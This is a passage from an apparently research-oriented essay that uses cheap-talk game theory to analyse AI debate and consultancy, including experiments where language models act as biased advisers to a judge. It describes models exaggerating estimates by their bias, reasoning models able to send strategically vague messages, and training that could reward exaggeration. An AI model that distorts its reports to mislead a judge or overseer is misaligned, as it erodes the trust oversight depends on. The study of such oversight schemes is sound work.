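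Because the intervals grow, Bob is more informative when he speaks against his own interest. He wants high estimates, so he can be fairly precise about low risks but has to be vague about high ones. Alice wants low estimates, so she can be precise when she admits that a change is dangerous, but her assurances that a change is safe cover a wide range of risks.

### How much the judge loses

The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several values of b. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) used the four smallest values to test language models. The loss is the judge's expected squared error.

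| Bias b | Intervals | Boundaries | Judge's estimates | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.011, 0.054, 0.137, 0.260, 0.423, 0.626, 0.869 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.007, 0.180, 0.673 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.0833 |

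Suppose b = 0.04 and the code change has a 30 per cent chance of failing. Bob tells the judge that θ lies between 0.18 and 0.51, and the judge answers 0.345, close to the 0.34 Bob wants. If the chance of failure is 52 per cent, Bob puts it in the top interval and the judge answers 0.755, far above the 0.56 he wants. He accepts this because the next lower estimate, 0.345, is slightly further from what he wants.

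With b = 0.12, the judge learns one bit, whether θ is above or below 0.26. If the judge could reliably learn whether θ is above or below 1/2, that would also be one bit, but the loss would be only 0.021. Bob's bias moves the boundary away from the middle of the scale, which makes the bit less useful.

The loss has a simple formula. In an interval of length ℓ, the judge's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so each interval contributes ℓ³/12. Adding these up for N intervals that grow by 4b gives

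1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss if the N intervals were equal in length, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. For b = 0.04 and N = 4, the two terms are 0.0052 and 0.0080.

When b is small, the best equilibrium has a loss of about b/3, so the judge's typical error (the square root of the loss) is much larger than the bias. With b = 0.01, Bob wants to move the judge's estimate by only one percentage point, but the typical error is almost six points. The judge would do much better to let Bob choose the estimate. He would choose θ + 0.01, and the loss would be b², or 0.0001.

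*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that this is nearly the best possible rule for a judge who can make a binding promise. The best rule, for b up to 1/2, is to accept any estimate Bob names up to 1 − b and to use 1 − b when he would like to go higher. Without a binding promise the rule fails, because the judge will want to subtract b from whatever number Bob names, and Bob will name a higher number in anticipation. Most of the loss therefore comes from the judge and Bob second-guessing each other.

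### Why this is a best case

There is an equilibrium for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. With b = 0.04, Bob and the judge could use one, two, three or four intervals. The equilibrium with one interval is called babbling, and it exists even when b is tiny. If the judge ignores everything Bob says, Bob has no reason to make his messages informative, and if his messages carry no information, the judge is right to ignore them. The losses in the table are therefore the smallest the judge can expect in equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the judge and Bob will reach the best one.

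There are two reasons to expect something better than babbling. Bob's expected loss equals the judge's plus b², so before he learns θ, he also prefers the equilibrium with the most intervals. Small departures from the model also favour that equilibrium. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a result by Chen in which a few speakers always tell the truth and a few listeners believe whatever they hear. Under an additional condition on strategies, only one equilibrium remains, and it approaches the most informative one as the honest speakers and naive listeners become rarer. If some AI speakers are honest by training, the same reasoning could apply to them.

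### What a judge gains by asking questions

Bob has so far sent a single message, but in a consultancy the judge can question the speaker for as long as needed. Extra rounds make little difference when the bias is small. Goltsman and colleagues proved that however long the two talk, the judge's loss cannot fall below b(1 − b)/3. For b = 0.01, 0.04 and 0.12, this bound is 0.0033, 0.0128 and 0.0352. A single message already achieves the bound to four decimal places when b is 0.01 or 0.12. When b is 0.04, questioning can reduce the loss by at most 3 per cent.

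When b is at most 1/8, a scheme devised by Krishna and Morgan reaches the floor in two rounds. Bob first says whether θ is above or below a threshold. At the same time, he and the judge exchange random messages that work like a coin toss neither controls. If θ is above the threshold, the coin toss determines whether Bob says more or the conversation ends. Because his payoff falls with the square of the error, Bob dislikes uncertainty about the final estimate, so he reveals more in the first round to avoid it. The judge's gain comes from the random ending, not from the content of the questions.

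Blume and colleagues found that an unreliable channel can help in a similar way. Suppose b = 0.1 and one message in 126 arrives as random noise. The judge must then allow for the chance that a message is noise, which raises the estimate for the lowest values of θ towards what Bob wants. This makes three intervals possible instead of two, and the loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300 even though noise replaces some messages.

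Longer conversations matter more when the bias is large. At b = 0.25, a single message conveys no information, but Krishna and Morgan constructed conversations that convey some for biases up to about 0.35. Above 0.5, nothing Bob says can help, even if the judge can make binding promises.

These results assume that the judge knows nothing about the code and cannot check what the consultant says. A real judge may ask the consultant to point to the line that causes the problem, or may notice that two answers contradict each other. The cheap-talk model leaves out such evidence, so the small gains above do not show that questioning is useless in practice.

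The standard consultancy is also harsher than the Crawford and Sobel model in one respect, because the consultant must defend an assigned answer to a yes-or-no question. If all its messages are cheap talk, it will pick the one most likely to get that answer accepted, whether or not the answer is true. The verdict then cannot depend on the truth, and the information loss is 1. When judges in a consultancy do better than chance, something outside the model must explain it, such as quotations they can check or a consultant that argues less well for a false answer. The model fits better when the consultant argues for its own answer, as in the version by Elasky and colleagues, and its role only shifts what it wants the judge to conclude.

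### Language models that reveal too much

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play Bob's part. Each prompt gave the model the value of θ to six decimal places, the bias b and the model's aim, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The researchers used 200 values of θ, five values of b (zero and the four smallest in the table) and three wordings: one that was neutral, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that stressed honesty.

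The first run covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers then added GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, which are reasoning models, meaning they work through a problem before answering. Further experiments brought the total to 39,569 calls.

To measure how informative the messages were, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated the share of uncertainty about θ's bin that a message removes. This normalised information is 0 for babbling and 1 for full revelation. In the most informative equilibrium, it is 0.53 at b = 0.01 and falls to 0.18 at b = 0.12. In the first run, the models' messages scored 0.94 and 0.78 at those biases. Llama passed only one of 15 checks on whether it understood the two players' aims, so it may have just repeated the number in its prompt. But the other three models also scored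 far above the equilibrium.

As the theory predicted, the score fell as the bias grew. But the models mostly reported the truth plus their bias, rather than sending the vague messages that the theory predicts. Lines fitted to the numbers that the first four models reported had slopes between 0.90 and 1.00, and intercepts within 0.01 of b at every bias. With θ = 0.30 and b = 0.04, a typical model would report a number close to 0.34.

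A judge who knows the bias can undo this by subtracting 0.04. Even a judge who takes 0.34 at face value has a squared error of b², or 0.0016, compared with 0.0132 in the best equilibrium. The same holds for every bias in the experiment, so a naive judge facing one of these models would do better than a fully rational judge facing a fully rational Bob. But a judge who doesn't know the size of the bias can't subtract it.

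The wording of the prompt had little effect on the score. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff, rather than stressing honesty, changed the score by less than 0.04, and the direction of the change depended on how the researchers interpreted the messages. The models could have a strong habit of reporting numbers accurately. The payoff mentioned in the prompt could also be a weak incentive, since the models received no reward for earning it.

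### A judge who could not read numbers

The result depends on how well the judge reads the messages. Instead of a human or AI judge, the experiment used a statistical program, the decoder, which learned to estimate θ from a message by training on pairs of messages and true values. One version relied entirely on text embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. Embeddings poorly capture the size of a number such as 0.0592, and over 98 per cent of the first run's messages contained a number.

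This decoder missed much of the information in the messages, which could easily have made the models seem to be playing the most informative equilibrium. Its average score at positive biases was 0.30, and that equilibrium would give 0.32. When b was zero, the models simply reported θ, yet the decoder explained only about half of the variation in it. A decoder that used only the stated number scored 0.70, and one that also used embeddings for messages without a number scored 0.86.

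The researchers found another fault in their method for counting intervals. It penalised each additional interval so heavily that it could never find more than two, even when a speaker perfectly played an equilibrium with seven. They replaced it with a method they had first tested on artificial speakers whose strategies they knew.

A weak judge in a real debate could make the same mistake as the embedding decoder. An informative message is useful only if the judge can interpret it, and the decoder had already seen many earlier messages together with the correct answers, an advantage the judge may lack.

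### What reasoning models can do with a hint

The models may have reported the truth plus their bias because they could not work out anything more strategic. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, and nothing else about it, then checked how often the message named the correct interval. In a control experiment, they told the models a number that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. The table gives the range across the four positive biases.

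| Model | Correct interval, true number given | Correct interval, impossible number given |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four models from the first run | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models can often find the boundaries when told how many there should be, but the older models cannot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, made up boundaries, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not use the number. The control shows that much of the reasoning models' success depended on being given the right number. When it was wrong, most of them almost never returned to the true equilibrium, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash did so with any regularity.

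Following the hint could also make the speaker worse off. With b = 0.01, a speaker who reveals everything has an expected loss of b², or 0.0001, if the judge decodes its messages correctly. In the most informative equilibrium, the expected loss is 0.0034. When the reasoning models received the hint, their loss rose from roughly 0.0001 to 0.0034. A model that reports precisely may therefore score well on its stated payoff, as long as the judge interprets its messages based on how the model actually behaves.

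### People do it too

Human speakers also reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that people passed on less information as their interests diverged from the listener's, as Crawford and Sobel predict. But their messages were consistently more informative than in the best equilibrium, and listeners relied on them more. Both sides still earned about what that equilibrium predicts, so the extra information brought them little on average.

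One possible explanation is that speakers in laboratory games have to state a number, which makes it awkward to be vague. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 people in Pittsburgh. The speaker saw a whole number between −100 and 100, and the listener had to guess it. The speaker wanted the guess to be too high by 40 in half the rounds and by 80 in the other half, which are biases of about 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, a speaker with the smaller bias can reveal at most which of two intervals the number is in, while one with the larger bias can only babble, which tells the listener nothing.

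Some speakers chose a number on a slider, and others could type whatever they liked. The correlation between the true number and the listener's guess was 0.47 with the slider and 0.64 with free text. Free text made the messages more informative, the opposite of what Minozzi and Woon had expected. Debaters also communicate in free text, so the vagueness that the theory predicts may be rare among them too.

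The game's difficulty may matter more than the form of the messages. *Cheap Talk Games* tested Taiwanese subjects on a version with five possible truths and a simpler one with three. The subjects revealed too much in both, but their behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. Some of the excess honesty may therefore come from subjects not seeing how to exploit the listener.

Listeners also misjudge how much to trust a speaker. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, review experiments in which listeners trusted a speaker too much even though they knew the speaker's incentives, and others in which listeners were too cautious. A judge who knows that Bob adds 0.04 may therefore subtract too little or too much.

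### What training could change

Reporting θ + b is not an equilibrium strategy. If the judge subtracts 0.04 from every report, a model with θ = 0.30 can report 0.38 instead of 0.34 and get the estimate it wants. If developers train the model against this judge and reward it by its biased payoff, it will probably learn to do this. If they then train the judge to subtract 0.08, the model can report 0.42. Because the scale ends at 1, the model eventually gives many risky changes the same report of 1, and the judge can no longer tell them apart.

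The process could end in the most informative equilibrium or in something worse. With b = 0.04, the judge's loss would rise from about 0.001 in the first run of the experiment to at least 0.013, and to 0.083 if communication broke down completely. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned to play this game through reinforcement learning and tended to send less informative messages as the bias grew. Because those agents were trained in the game, unlike the language models, they are a better guide to how rewards might affect communication.

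How much the judge can learn depends heavily on whether the judge adapts before the reward is calculated. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a speaker who could commit in advance to a way of reporting would choose to tell the truth, because its expected loss is the judge's plus b². Training could imitate such a commitment by scoring each version of the model with a judge who has already learned how that version reports. The model would then gain nothing from systematic exaggeration, and vagueness would increase its loss by as much as the judge's. Keeping the judge fixed while the model learns is simpler, but it rewards exaggeration.

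The experiment with hints suggests that newer models have much of the skill needed to play strategically, though they don't use it unprompted. Their openness in this game therefore looks more like default behavior than a limit on their ability, and training might change that default. The game was also unusually simple, with one message about one number and a bias stated in the prompt. A bias that a model acquires from its role during training may affect its messages differently. Adding a second speaker also changes the judge's situation, even if both debaters are fully strategic.

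## Two speakers whose biases the judge knows

A judge who hears two speakers can compare what they say. If both speakers know the true answer, the judge can learn it fully this way, even when the judge would learn nothing from either speaker alone. Whether this works depends on which way the biases point, who speaks first, and how the judge reacts to disagreement.

The question is still how likely the code change is to fail, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. Alice and Bob now both observe θ exactly, all their messages are cheap talk, and the judge knows both biases.

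### Two speakers who both want a higher estimate

Suppose for the moment that Alice and Bob both attack the change. Alice wants the judge's estimate to be 0.10 too high and Bob wants it 0.04 too high. They report at the same time, without hearing each other, and the judge uses the lower report.

Suppose θ is 0.30 and Bob reports 0.30. Alice wants 0.40, but a higher report from her has no effect, and a lower one would move the estimate further from 0.40. Bob is in the same position if Alice reports 0.30, so neither has a reason to deviate, and the judge learns θ exactly. The argument works for upward biases of any size. The rule comes from *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), which is otherwise about speakers who take turns.

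The equilibrium's weakness, however, is that Alice loses nothing by reporting 0.40. If Bob tells the truth, the judge still answers 0.30, and if Bob exaggerates too, the estimate rises, which Alice likes. Bob likewise loses nothing by reporting 0.34. If both report the estimates they want, the judge answers 0.34. Revelation is then incomplete, but the judge's loss of 0.0016 is still far smaller than in the best equilibrium with Bob alone.

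### Opposed biases

If Alice defends the change again, she wants the estimate to be 0.04 too low, while Bob wants it to be 0.04 too high. Taking the lower report would let Alice make the decision, and taking the higher one would let Bob make it. The judge can still believe them when they agree, but it is harder to know what to do when they disagree.

Suppose Alice reports 0.29 and Bob reports 0.30. If 0.29 is the truth, Bob has lied. He wants the judge to answer 0.33, so he prefers any estimate between 0.29 and 0.37 to the truth, and the judge must avoid that range or Bob will gain by lying. If 0.30 is the truth, Alice has lied, and the judge must avoid everything between 0.22 and 0.30. The judge can't tell which of them lied, so the estimate must fall outside both ranges, which means it must be at most 0.22 or at least 0.37.

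Full revelation is possible only if, for every pair of conflicting reports, the judge has an answer that punishes both speakers. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that for a single question graded from 0 to 1, with speakers biased in opposite directions, this holds exactly when the sizes of the biases, b_A and b_B, add up to at most 1/2. Each speaker rules out a range twice as wide as its bias, so when the two ranges overlap, they cover less than 2(b_A + b_B) of the scale. If 2(b_A + b_B) is at most 1, some answer is always left over. If it is more than 1, some pair of reports leaves the judge with no answer that punishes both.

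Two speakers with opposed biases of 0.25 can reveal everything to the judge, even though a single speaker with a bias of that size can reveal nothing.

### Odd beliefs after a disagreement

With biases of 0.25, one rule that works is for the judge to answer 0 after any disagreement in which Bob's report is at least 1/2. If the speakers disagree and Bob's report is below 1/2, the judge answers 1/2 if Alice's report is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. For example, if Alice says 0.29 and Bob says 0.30, the judge answers 1, meaning that the change is certain to fail.

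The definition of equilibrium allows this because it requires the judge to follow Bayes' rule only after pairs of messages that can occur when everyone follows their equilibrium strategy. In a fully revealing equilibrium the speakers never disagree, so the judge may believe anything if they do. But the belief that the truth is 1 is hard to defend, because if only one speaker has deviated, the truth is 0.29 or 0.30. Smaller biases make the reaction less extreme, but it still isn't sensible. With biases of 0.04, a disagreement of one percentage point has to move the judge's estimate at least seven points beyond both reports.

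Real speakers make mistakes, so even honest ones often disagree slightly. If Alice and Bob each read the test results with a little error, a judge who hears 0.29 and 0.30 from honest speakers should conclude about 0.295. But then Bob can raise the estimate by exaggerating slightly, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Battaglini proved that, for one type of noise, opposed speakers cannot fully reveal the answer, even if the noise is very small.

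The judge may still come close to learning the truth. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, describe constructions by Ambrus and Lu and by Rubanov that come arbitrarily close to full revelation on a single question. These constructions still work when there is a small chance that a speaker has observed something unrelated to the truth. In these equilibria, though, the judge's answer can be far from both speakers' observations even when those observations are nearly the same.

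When both speakers are biased upward, the rule of taking the lower report handles small errors better. Reports of 0.29 and 0.30 give an estimate of 0.29, so a small mistake has a small effect. Meyer and colleagues call an equilibrium with this property robust. But their definition assumes that nobody expects the mistakes. A judge who knows that both speakers make independent errors of similar size would rather average the reports, and then a speaker can raise the estimate by 0.01 by adding 0.02 to its report.

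### Speakers who take turns

In a debate, the second speaker usually hears the first. Krishna and Morgan study a game in which one expert speaks, another hears the message and replies, and the judge then decides. They prove that no equilibrium of this game fully reveals what the experts know. Consulting both experts is never better than consulting one if their biases are in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed.

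The lower-report rule fails for same-direction biases when the speakers take turns, because the second speaker can join in the first's exaggeration. Let θ be 0.30 and suppose again that Alice wants the estimate 0.10 too high and Bob 0.04 too high. Alice speaks first and says 0.34. If the equilibrium were fully revealing, Bob could then send the message he would send if θ were 0.34, and the judge would believe them. Bob would do this because 0.34 is the estimate he wants, and Alice would be better off too. When they reported at the same time, Alice could not count on this, because Bob's honest report would hold the estimate at 0.30 whatever she said.

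An opponent has no incentive to join in. In one equilibrium with opposed biases of 0.04, Bob speaks first and either names a probability of at least 0.08 or says that it is below 0.08. If he names a figure, Alice either accepts it or names one at least 0.08 lower, which the judge then uses. The judge ignores smaller reductions.

The gap of 0.08 is twice Alice's bias. Suppose θ is 0.60, Bob reports it truthfully, and Alice wants the estimate to be 0.56. She could bring it down to 0.52, but that is as far from 0.56 as 0.60 is, so she gains nothing by objecting. If Bob says 0.61 instead, she can bring the estimate down to 0.53, which she prefers to 0.61. Any exaggeration therefore gives her a reason to object, and her objection leaves Bob worse off than if he had told the truth.

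The scheme fails only at the bottom of the scale. If θ is 0 and Bob says 0.05, Alice would need to name a figure below zero. The judge can't let her name 0 instead, because she would also do that if θ were 0.05. Bob can therefore exaggerate low risks safely, so the judge has to treat all values below 0.08 alike and answer 0.04. The loss is only about 0.00004.

### What a rebuttal adds

Krishna and Morgan show that letting the first speaker answer back can bring full revelation. The example above suggests why. Alice has no room to correct Bob near 0, but Bob would have plenty of room to correct Alice there. With opposed biases of 0.04, the following debate reveals θ exactly:

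1. Bob names a probability of at least 1/2 or says that it is lower.
2. If Bob has named a figure, Alice accepts it or names one at least 0.08 lower, and the judge uses the result. If Bob has said "lower", Alice names the probability.
3. In the second case, Bob accepts Alice's figure or names one at least 0.08 higher, and the judge uses the result.

Alice can correct Bob's figures in the upper half of the scale, and Bob can correct Alice's in the lower half. Bob gains nothing by choosing the wrong half. If he calls a low risk high, Alice brings the estimate below the truth. If he calls a high risk low, Alice can give the true figure, and no reply would then help him.

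The table compares what the judge can achieve when each speaker has a bias of 0.04.

| Arrangement | Judge's loss in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One speaker | 0.0132 |
| Same direction, taking turns | 0.0132 |
| Same direction, at the same time | 0 |
| Opposed, taking turns | above 0 but at most 0.00004 |
| Opposed, taking turns with a rebuttal | 0 |
| Opposed, at the same time | 0 |

These are best cases, since babbling is an equilibrium in every row. A rebuttal removes the loss at the end of the scale, but a debate with a rebuttal depends on precise numbers. If the judge thinks Alice's bias is 0.04 and it is really 0.05, Alice will attack honest figures. When Bob correctly says 0.60, she wants the judge to believe 0.55, so she prefers 0.52 to the truth. Errors in observation do similar damage, because if Alice reads the evidence as 0.60 and Bob honestly reports 0.61, she will name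 0.53.

### Questions with more than one part

So far the judge has wanted one number. Suppose the judge also needs to know what it would cost to repair the system if the change fails, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The truth is now a pair of numbers, and so is each speaker's bias.

In the easiest case, Alice's only bias is to make the failure risk look lower, and Bob's only bias is to make the repair cost look higher. The judge can take the cost from Alice and the risk from Bob. Each speaker then controls only the number it wants the judge to get right, so both tell the truth however large their biases are.

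Battaglini showed that the same idea works for almost any pair of biases. The judge asks each speaker a question that lets them move the answer only in a direction where they have nothing to gain. Suppose the true risk is 0.30 and the true cost is 0.50. Alice wants both numbers to be 0.10 too low, at 0.20 and 0.40. Bob wants the risk to be 0.10 too high, at 0.40, and the cost to be correct. The judge asks Alice for the risk and Bob for the sum of the two numbers, then subtracts Alice's number from Bob's to get the cost.

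If both are honest, Alice reports a risk of 0.30, Bob reports a sum of 0.80, and the judge concludes that the cost is 0.50. Alice wants the risk to look low, but she can't gain by understating it, because Bob's report fixes the sum and whatever she takes off the risk is added to the cost. If she says 0.20, the judge answers 0.20 for the risk and 0.60 for the cost. The risk is then what she wants, but the cost is 0.20 above her ideal, so her squared error rises from 0.02 to 0.04. Bob can't gain by lying either. He wants to distort only the risk, which Alice's report fixes, so a false sum would only make the estimate of the cost worse.

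In general, each speaker reports the position of the truth along the direction of the other speaker's bias. The two reports together identify the truth unless the biases lie on the same line. If Alice wants both numbers 0.10 too low and Bob wants both 0.10 too high, each would report the sum of the two numbers, and the judge could not work out the risk and the cost separately. Battaglini's result covers almost all pairs of biases, but this exception arises naturally in a debate where Alice defends the change on both risk and cost and Bob attacks it on both.

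The construction also doesn't require the judge to hold strange beliefs if the two numbers can take any value. Every pair of reports then corresponds to some possible truth, so the judge never has to decide what an impossible combination means.

### Limits on the possible answers

Most real quantities have limits. In the example, Bob reports a sum of 0.80. If Alice says the risk is 0.90, the cost would be −0.10, which is impossible, so the judge knows that someone has lied but not who. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) illustrates the problem with a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favours education and the other the military. Their reports can imply that the two programmes together need more than the whole budget, and the policymaker must then respond in a way that deters both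 advisers from sending such reports.

Ambrus and Takahashi extend Battaglini's condition for one question to any number of dimensions. Whenever the speakers' reports conflict, there must be a possible answer that would not reward either of them for lying. Small biases always satisfy this condition, but whether large biases do depends on the shape of the set of possible answers. If risk and cost can each be anything from 0 to 1, the possible answers form a square. Full revelation is always possible if the speakers don't pull either number in opposite directions, because the judge can then threaten them with a corner of the square that both dislike. If they pull at least one number in opposite directions and one speaker's bias is above 1/2 on both numbers, full revelation is impossible, even if the other speaker is only slightly biased.

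If the possible answers form a disc, there are no corners to use. On a disc of radius 1, full revelation requires either that the biases point in exactly the same direction or that neither is larger than 1. Adding a second number to the question therefore doesn't remove the problem of large, opposed biases, although it seemed to when the answers had no limits.

The limits are stricter if a small disagreement between the speakers may cause only a small change in the judge's estimate. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the judge is estimating two numbers whose possible values form a bounded region without corners, no fully revealing equilibrium meets this requirement, even for very small biases, unless the biases point the same way. But under mild conditions, the best equilibrium that meets the requirement stays informative even when the biases are very large, as long as they are not exactly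 opposite.

Meyer and colleagues are more optimistic about ranges with corners. They assume that the biases may be arbitrarily large and that the judge knows at most their directions. If full revelation is possible under these conditions, a robust version of it also exists. In the easy case, where Alice wants the judge to estimate a lower risk and Bob wants a higher cost estimate, both can report both numbers, and the judge can use the higher of the two risks and the lower of the two costs. This extends the lower-report rule to two questions, and a small error by either speaker changes the estimate only slightly.

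### When one answer gives away another

Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, raise a different problem, which is that a judge can often infer something about one number from what a speaker says about another. Suppose risky changes also tend to be expensive to repair. If Alice is the only speaker and reports a low risk, the judge will lower the cost estimate too. Alice wants both estimates to be low, so reporting a low risk helps her on both.

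Levy and Razin analyse this for a single speaker in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, an earlier version of the work. Even if the speaker and the judge agree completely about one direction, a speaker with a very large bias will choose each message for what it implies about the direction in which they disagree. Levy and Razin show that when the bias is very large, informative equilibria exist only under special coincidences, which a slight change in the prior or the speaker's preferences would destroy. The supplement to the 2007 article proves a related bound for a broad class of preferences. If the prior meets a certain condition and the bias is large enough, the judge will almost always choose from a limited number of answers.

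Battaglini's construction avoids the problem because Bob's report already fixes the quantity on which Alice and the judge disagree. In the worked example, Bob gives the sum exactly, so nothing Alice says about the risk can change the judge's estimate of the sum. Levy and Razin point out that this relies on both speakers knowing exactly the same thing. If Bob's figure contains an error, the judge will also use Alice's report to estimate the sum. A low reported risk then suggests a low sum, so Alice has a reason to understate the risk. Their 2007 article therefore considers several speakers with noisy information.

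### A laboratory test with two speakers

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested whether people find the fully revealing equilibrium. They recruited 249 students at New York University. In each group of three, two speakers saw a randomly chosen point on each of two circles, and the listener had to guess both points. Each circle had 360 positions, giving 129,600 possible pairs. Circles have no ends, which rules out the impossible combinations that Ambrus and Takahashi worry about.

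Each speaker recommended a point on each circle. The listener saw both recommendations and knew both speakers' biases. In each round, each participant earned $20 minus $8 for every 45 degrees between the listener's choice and that participant's own ideal point, but never less than $5. Participants changed roles during the first 15 rounds, then all played five more rounds as listeners, using recommendations from earlier groups.

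Each speaker's bias had an overall size of about 60 degrees, and the two speakers' biases were at right angles to each other. The treatments differed only in how the biases lined up with the two circles. In the simplest treatment, each speaker was unbiased on one circle and biased by 60 degrees on the other. In the fully rotated treatment, the speakers had biases of −45 and +45 degrees on the first circle, and both had a bias of +45 degrees on the second. The partly rotated treatment lay in between. In theory, full revelation is equally possible in all three.

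The table gives results from the last five rounds. Efficiency is 0 per cent if the listener does no better than under babbling and 100 per cent under full revelation.

| Treatment | Efficiency | Choices that were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Each speaker unbiased on one circle | 77% | 58 of 240 |
| Partly rotated | 56% | 1 of 665 in the two rotated treatments together |
| Fully rotated | 39% | |

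Getting both points exactly right 58 times out of 240 is impressive when there are 129,600 possibilities. But this success almost disappeared when Vespa and Wilson rotated the biases, which left the strategic problem unchanged.

Speakers exaggerated in the direction of their own bias. In the simplest treatment, the first speaker added an average of 48 degrees on the circle where the bias was 60, and almost nothing on the other circle. In the fully rotated treatment, the speakers added between 52 and 62 degrees, more than their biases of 45. The direction became less consistent with rotation, with 82 per cent of recommendations within 10 degrees of the predicted direction in the simplest treatment and 49 per cent in the fully rotated one.

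Exaggeration of this kind need not hurt a listener who knows which direction each speaker exaggerates in, even if the listener doesn't know by how much. Suppose that in the fully rotated treatment the true point is 100 on the first circle and 200 on the second, and that each speaker exaggerates by the same amount on both circles. The first speaker subtracts 60 on the first circle and adds 60 on the second, recommending 40 and 260. The other speaker adds 40 on both, recommending 140 and 240. On the first circle the speakers exaggerate in opposite directions, so the gap between their recommendations, 100, is the sum of their exaggerations. On the second they exaggerate in the same direction, so the gap, 20, is how much more the first speaker exaggerates. The listener can work out from these two gaps that the exaggerations are 60 and 40, and then undo them to get the correct answers, 100 and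 200.

Listeners instead treated each circle as a separate problem. In the rotated treatments, Vespa and Wilson found that a difference on one circle had no significant effect on the guess for the other. When the speakers' biases were opposed, most listeners averaged the recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased speaker. When the biases pointed the same way, most took the lower recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the bias. This is close to the lower-report rule, with a correction for speakers who exaggerate in the same direction.

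These habits are sensible within a single circle, but they waste information. In the fully rotated treatment, the best rule that treats the circles separately would have reached 59 per cent efficiency, and the rule that combines them would have reached 72 per cent. Noise in the recommendations explains at most half of the shortfall from full revelation. Averaging also rewards speakers who exaggerate more, so results might get worse once speakers learn how listeners behave.

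The experiment suggests that whoever sets the questions has a good deal of influence. People judge reasonably well when they can ask each speaker about something on which that speaker has no bias. Otherwise, they may do better to apply the formula mechanically, which requires knowing the directions of the biases.

Vespa and Wilson also describe an independent experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang, whose results in a similar simple setting were consistent with full revelation. Revelation fell significantly when speakers could send reports that implied an impossible answer, as Ambrus and Takahashi's theory would suggest.

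### How well AI debate fits these models

AI debate meets some of the theory's assumptions by design. Two copies of the same model can read the same code and test results, so they can be nearly equally informed, as the theory assumes. The designer chooses whether they write at the same time or in turn, and whether there is a rebuttal. Debates usually have several rounds and opposed roles, an arrangement that Krishna and Morgan's results support when the speakers' biases are opposed.

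Some debate designs, however, would give the two speakers different information. Suppose Alice knows how likely the change is to contain a fault, and Bob knows how likely production traffic is to trigger it. The judge needs the product of the two probabilities. McGee and Yang (2011), in *Cheap Talk with Two Senders and Complementary Information*, show that full revelation is impossible in a case like this, because neither speaker can contradict the other. Each reveals only a range, much as a single speaker would. In their basic model, how much the speakers reveal depends on the size of their biases, not on whether the biases are opposed. The more one speaker reveals, the less the other gains by distorting, so openness by one encourages openness by the other.

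Even two copies of a model with the same evidence will not observe θ exactly, and they may make different mistakes, so their disagreements are often honest. An equilibrium in which a one-point disagreement moves the estimate a lot would regularly punish honest debaters. The exact versions of full revelation are therefore a poor guide to practice. The lower-report rule and its extension to several questions are more promising, at least when errors are small.

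In most of these equilibria, the judge learns the truth because both speakers report it or because one accepts the other's figure. Neither can happen when one debater is assigned to defend "safe" and the other "unsafe", so the judge sees a disagreement in every debate. The original game and the version by Elasky and colleagues avoid this by letting the debaters agree. Debaters with assigned sides could still agree on intermediate facts, such as which tests failed, if the rules let them concede a point without losing the debate.

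The judge must also know something about the biases, and how much depends on the scheme. For the rebuttal scheme, the judge must know the size of each bias almost exactly. For Battaglini's construction, the judge needs to know only the directions, and for the lower-report rule, only that both biases point upwards. Even experienced tournament adjudicators were often wrong about the size of the bias on individual motions, so a rule that depends only on direction is easier to trust.

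## Biases that are shared or unknown

When two debaters want opposite things, one usually gains by correcting the other's exaggerations. This safeguard weakens if both are biased in the same direction, and the judge may not know what their biases are. Both problems are likely in AI debate, because the debaters are often copies of one model whose biases nobody has measured precisely.

### The opposed part and the shared part

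Let a debater's bias be positive if it wants the judge's estimate to be too high and negative if it wants it too low. Any pair of biases b_A and b_B then has two parts:

shared part = (b_A + b_B)/2

opposed part = (b_B − b_A)/2

Alice's bias is the shared part minus the opposed part, and Bob's is the sum of the two. If Alice wants the estimate 0.02 too low and Bob wants it 0.10 too high, the shared part is 0.04 and the opposed part is 0.06.

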